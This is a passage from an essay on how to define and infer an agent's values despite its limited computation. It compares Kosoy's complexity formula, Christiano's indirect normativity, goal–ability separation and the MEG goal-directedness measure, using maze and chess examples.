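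Freely choosing the logical prior also risks overfitting, as Kosoy acknowledged, because a suitable prior can explain almost anything an agent does before it has thought for long. One possible explanation for both turns in the two mazes is that the agent prefers the blue exit but, until it searches further, wrongly expects the right turn in maze A to lead there. Seeing the agent choose after a longer search could refute this explanation, but this agent never searches more than three steps. Kosoy expected the correct theory to balance overfitting and underfitting, because human values seem a natural description of people even to an outsider, but conceded that this argument was not impeccable.

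Kosoy imagined an alien species, the Zerg, with its own values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied cooperative Zerg for many generations, they would probably come to understand what the Zerg value. Kosoy concluded that a mathematical procedure could do the same, much as one can describe mathematically how scientists infer physical laws. Christiano doubted that even people have a utility function to find, because they may consist of several processes with different preferences, or have preferences that change over time, depend on the options available or conflict with what they would like to prefer. Kosoy answered that a utility function need not describe behaviour well as long as it is a good guide to what the agent should do. People who discover a bias in themselves usually think they acted stupidly, not that they have no idea what they want.

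This reply is convincing for the chess player, who will agree that her losing move was a mistake. It is less convincing for someone torn between two careers, who may regret either choice without being able to say which would have been right.

Wei Dai, another participant, asked what would happen if many Zerg believed that their values depended on unsolved philosophical problems. Kosoy proposed treating these problems as logical uncertainty too. Suppose the Zerg hold "rubes" sacred and "bleggs" abhorrent. They all agree that red cubes are rubes and blue eggs are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. If they would conclude, given enough time, that blue cubes are rubes, then blue cubes already have positive value for them. This approach works if all sufficiently long discussions among the Zerg would end the same way. If the answer depended on who spoke first, the logical facts about their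 reasoning would not determine what they value now.

### What the agent would choose after long thought

Kosoy's definition relies on what agents would conclude with more time, and Christiano's proposal, indirect normativity, defines values directly in terms of such conclusions. A hypothetical person in a simulated environment can think for an extremely long time, then writes down a score for every action open to an AI. The AI should choose the action that it expects to score highest, given its uncertainty about what the person would write. The definition needs no theory of bias or bargaining, because whoever is deliberating can deal with both.

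For many failures to compute, the definition gives the natural answer. If the agent in maze B would search further given more time, it would find the orange exit and choose it. But more time doesn't help if the agent's program always stops after three steps, and a program that is boundedly optimal for a one-second decision may be poorly suited to a year of thought. We could give the agent a better program, but then we would have to decide which improvements preserve its values, and that requires some idea of what those values are.

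Long deliberation may also change the values it is meant to reveal. Christiano expects the way people's conflicting preferences develop to depend on the path their reflection takes. If two equally reasonable ways of reflecting would lead the same person to different conclusions, the definition needs either a rule for choosing between the conclusions or a reason to accept both.

Nobody could run such a simulation in full. Christiano does not think this rules out the approach, since a person can try to maximise the output of a process too long to compute, for instance by staying alive and gathering resources until they know more. Kosoy doubts that an AI could pursue such a goal well. People can judge how likely mathematical claims are to be true because they have experience of claims with short proofs, but the result of a vast deliberation does not resemble those claims.

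Kosoy hoped that an AI could instead learn to infer values from simulated agents whose utility functions are known, and then apply what it learned to people. Christiano replied that these agents and their surroundings would have to be as sophisticated as people in the real world, and that developers would build powerful AI before they could simulate anything so human-like. Both definitions may therefore be correct but useless to an observer with limited computation. They are also hard to test, because no feedback would reveal that a procedure for extracting values had given the wrong ones. Kosoy agreed that this was a very hard problem, and suggested checking how the extracted utility function ranks simple, precisely described scenarios.

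### Separating goals from ability

Another approach is to measure an agent's intelligence before identifying its goals. Energy and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so we can call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to acquire them. By this measure, a machine that makes paperclips is not less intelligent because it makes no staples. We then look for the agent's goals by asking which changes to it would alter what it eventually does but leave its intelligence the same.

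Suppose an agent assigns values to three states and always moves to the best state it can reach. From "start" it can go to "left" or "right", where it then stays. The values of left and right can be any numbers, but the value of start must equal the larger of the two. Changing only the value of start would make the agent's valuations inconsistent, whereas changing the value of left or right would give it a different goal. The same distinction applies to the agent's search and its goal in the mazes. Searching five steps instead of three would make it better at reaching most exits it might want, while swapping the values of orange (10) and blue (6) would change what it wants but not how it searches.

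To apply this test, an observer must know how the agent works inside and which changes are possible. Some features affect both ability and goals. A very impatient agent neglects to gather resources and so counts as less intelligent, even if it does prefer to have things sooner. A mouse's brain may contain no utility function, only learned estimates of how promising each situation is. It may be unclear which of these estimates correspond to the freely adjustable values of left and right.

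MacDermott and colleagues return to behaviour and develop Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the advantage in predicting an agent's actions that an observer gains by assuming a Boltzmann agent with utility function U instead of an agent that acts at random:

MEG(U) = max over β of E[log P_β(d) − log(1/n)], added up over the agent's decisions

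Here n is the number of actions available, P_β(d) is the probability that the Boltzmann model gives to the agent's decision d, and β may be negative. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, MEG is log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.19. Multiplying all utilities by a constant does not change MEG, and MEG is zero for anything the agent cannot affect.

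The researchers tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to succeed. When they allowed other utility functions, MEG stayed high with the larger goal, since the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and looked as if it wanted only those.

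MEG has the same problem with limited search as the Boltzmann model. If half the mazes are like maze A, the agent that searches three steps has a MEG of zero for either exit. If 70% are like maze B, its MEG is 0.08 for both exits, because the measure gives the same score to an agent that pursues a goal and one that avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, but that would make the agent seem to prefer blue.

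MEG also does not distinguish an agent's ends from its means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it seems at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. Any agent that never acts randomly also has the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so the observer has to exclude goals that refer to the actions themselves. The researchers therefore interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, and suggest that studying an agent's internal mechanisms could have advantages over studying its behaviour.

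### Wanting most what one does worst

Suppose Nora wants above all to win at chess. She sees only one move ahead and loses nearly every game. She is also an excellent knitter, but often puts her knitting aside to go to the chess club. A good definition should allow that winning at chess is what she values most.

Kosoy's complexity formula may imply that she values only knitting. Suppose that, in the units of the earlier table, a policy needs a complexity of 50 to match her knitting and another 10 to match her weak chess. The utility function and prior have a complexity of 5 for knitting and 25 for winning at chess.

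| Goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Utility function and prior | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knitting | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Chess | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Both | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Adding a goal raises g only if the skill it explains is more complex than the goal itself, and Nora's skill at chess is not. The best argument for still attributing the goal to her is that a policy covers every situation she might meet. If she could reliably checkmate a beginner in one move, and the prior gave such games enough weight, matching her play would take more skill. This argument would not apply to someone who did no better than a trivial rule even in the easiest games.

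MEG requires less of her. Suppose she repeatedly chooses between two moves and finds the better one 55% of the time. Each choice adds only 0.005 to her score, but 40,000 equally important choices add 200, so even slight skill eventually provides strong evidence. If she falls for the same traps so often that she picks the better move only 45% of the time, her unsigned score is the same, and her signed score makes her look as though she wants to lose.

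Deliberating for a few centuries would probably show that a chess player wants to win, unless she lost interest in chess along the way. Separating her goals from her ability would also identify winning as her goal if something in her brain directs her efforts towards winning and could direct them elsewhere without changing how capable she is.

An interpreter in the tradition of Davidson and Lewis could point out that Nora buys chess books, practises and tells her friends how much she wants to win. This is reasonable behaviour if she wants to win and believes that practice helps, even if it doesn't. The interpreter understands Nora correctly by considering whether her efforts make sense, while Kosoy's formula measures how much they achieve. But neither philosopher gave a formula for weighing such evidence against her good knitting and terrible chess.

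If values are inner states, Nora can want to win no matter how badly she plays. But it is hard to say which of her inner states are desires without mentioning what they would lead her to do. It would be strange to call a state a desire when it would never influence her choices, even if she knew exactly how to win.
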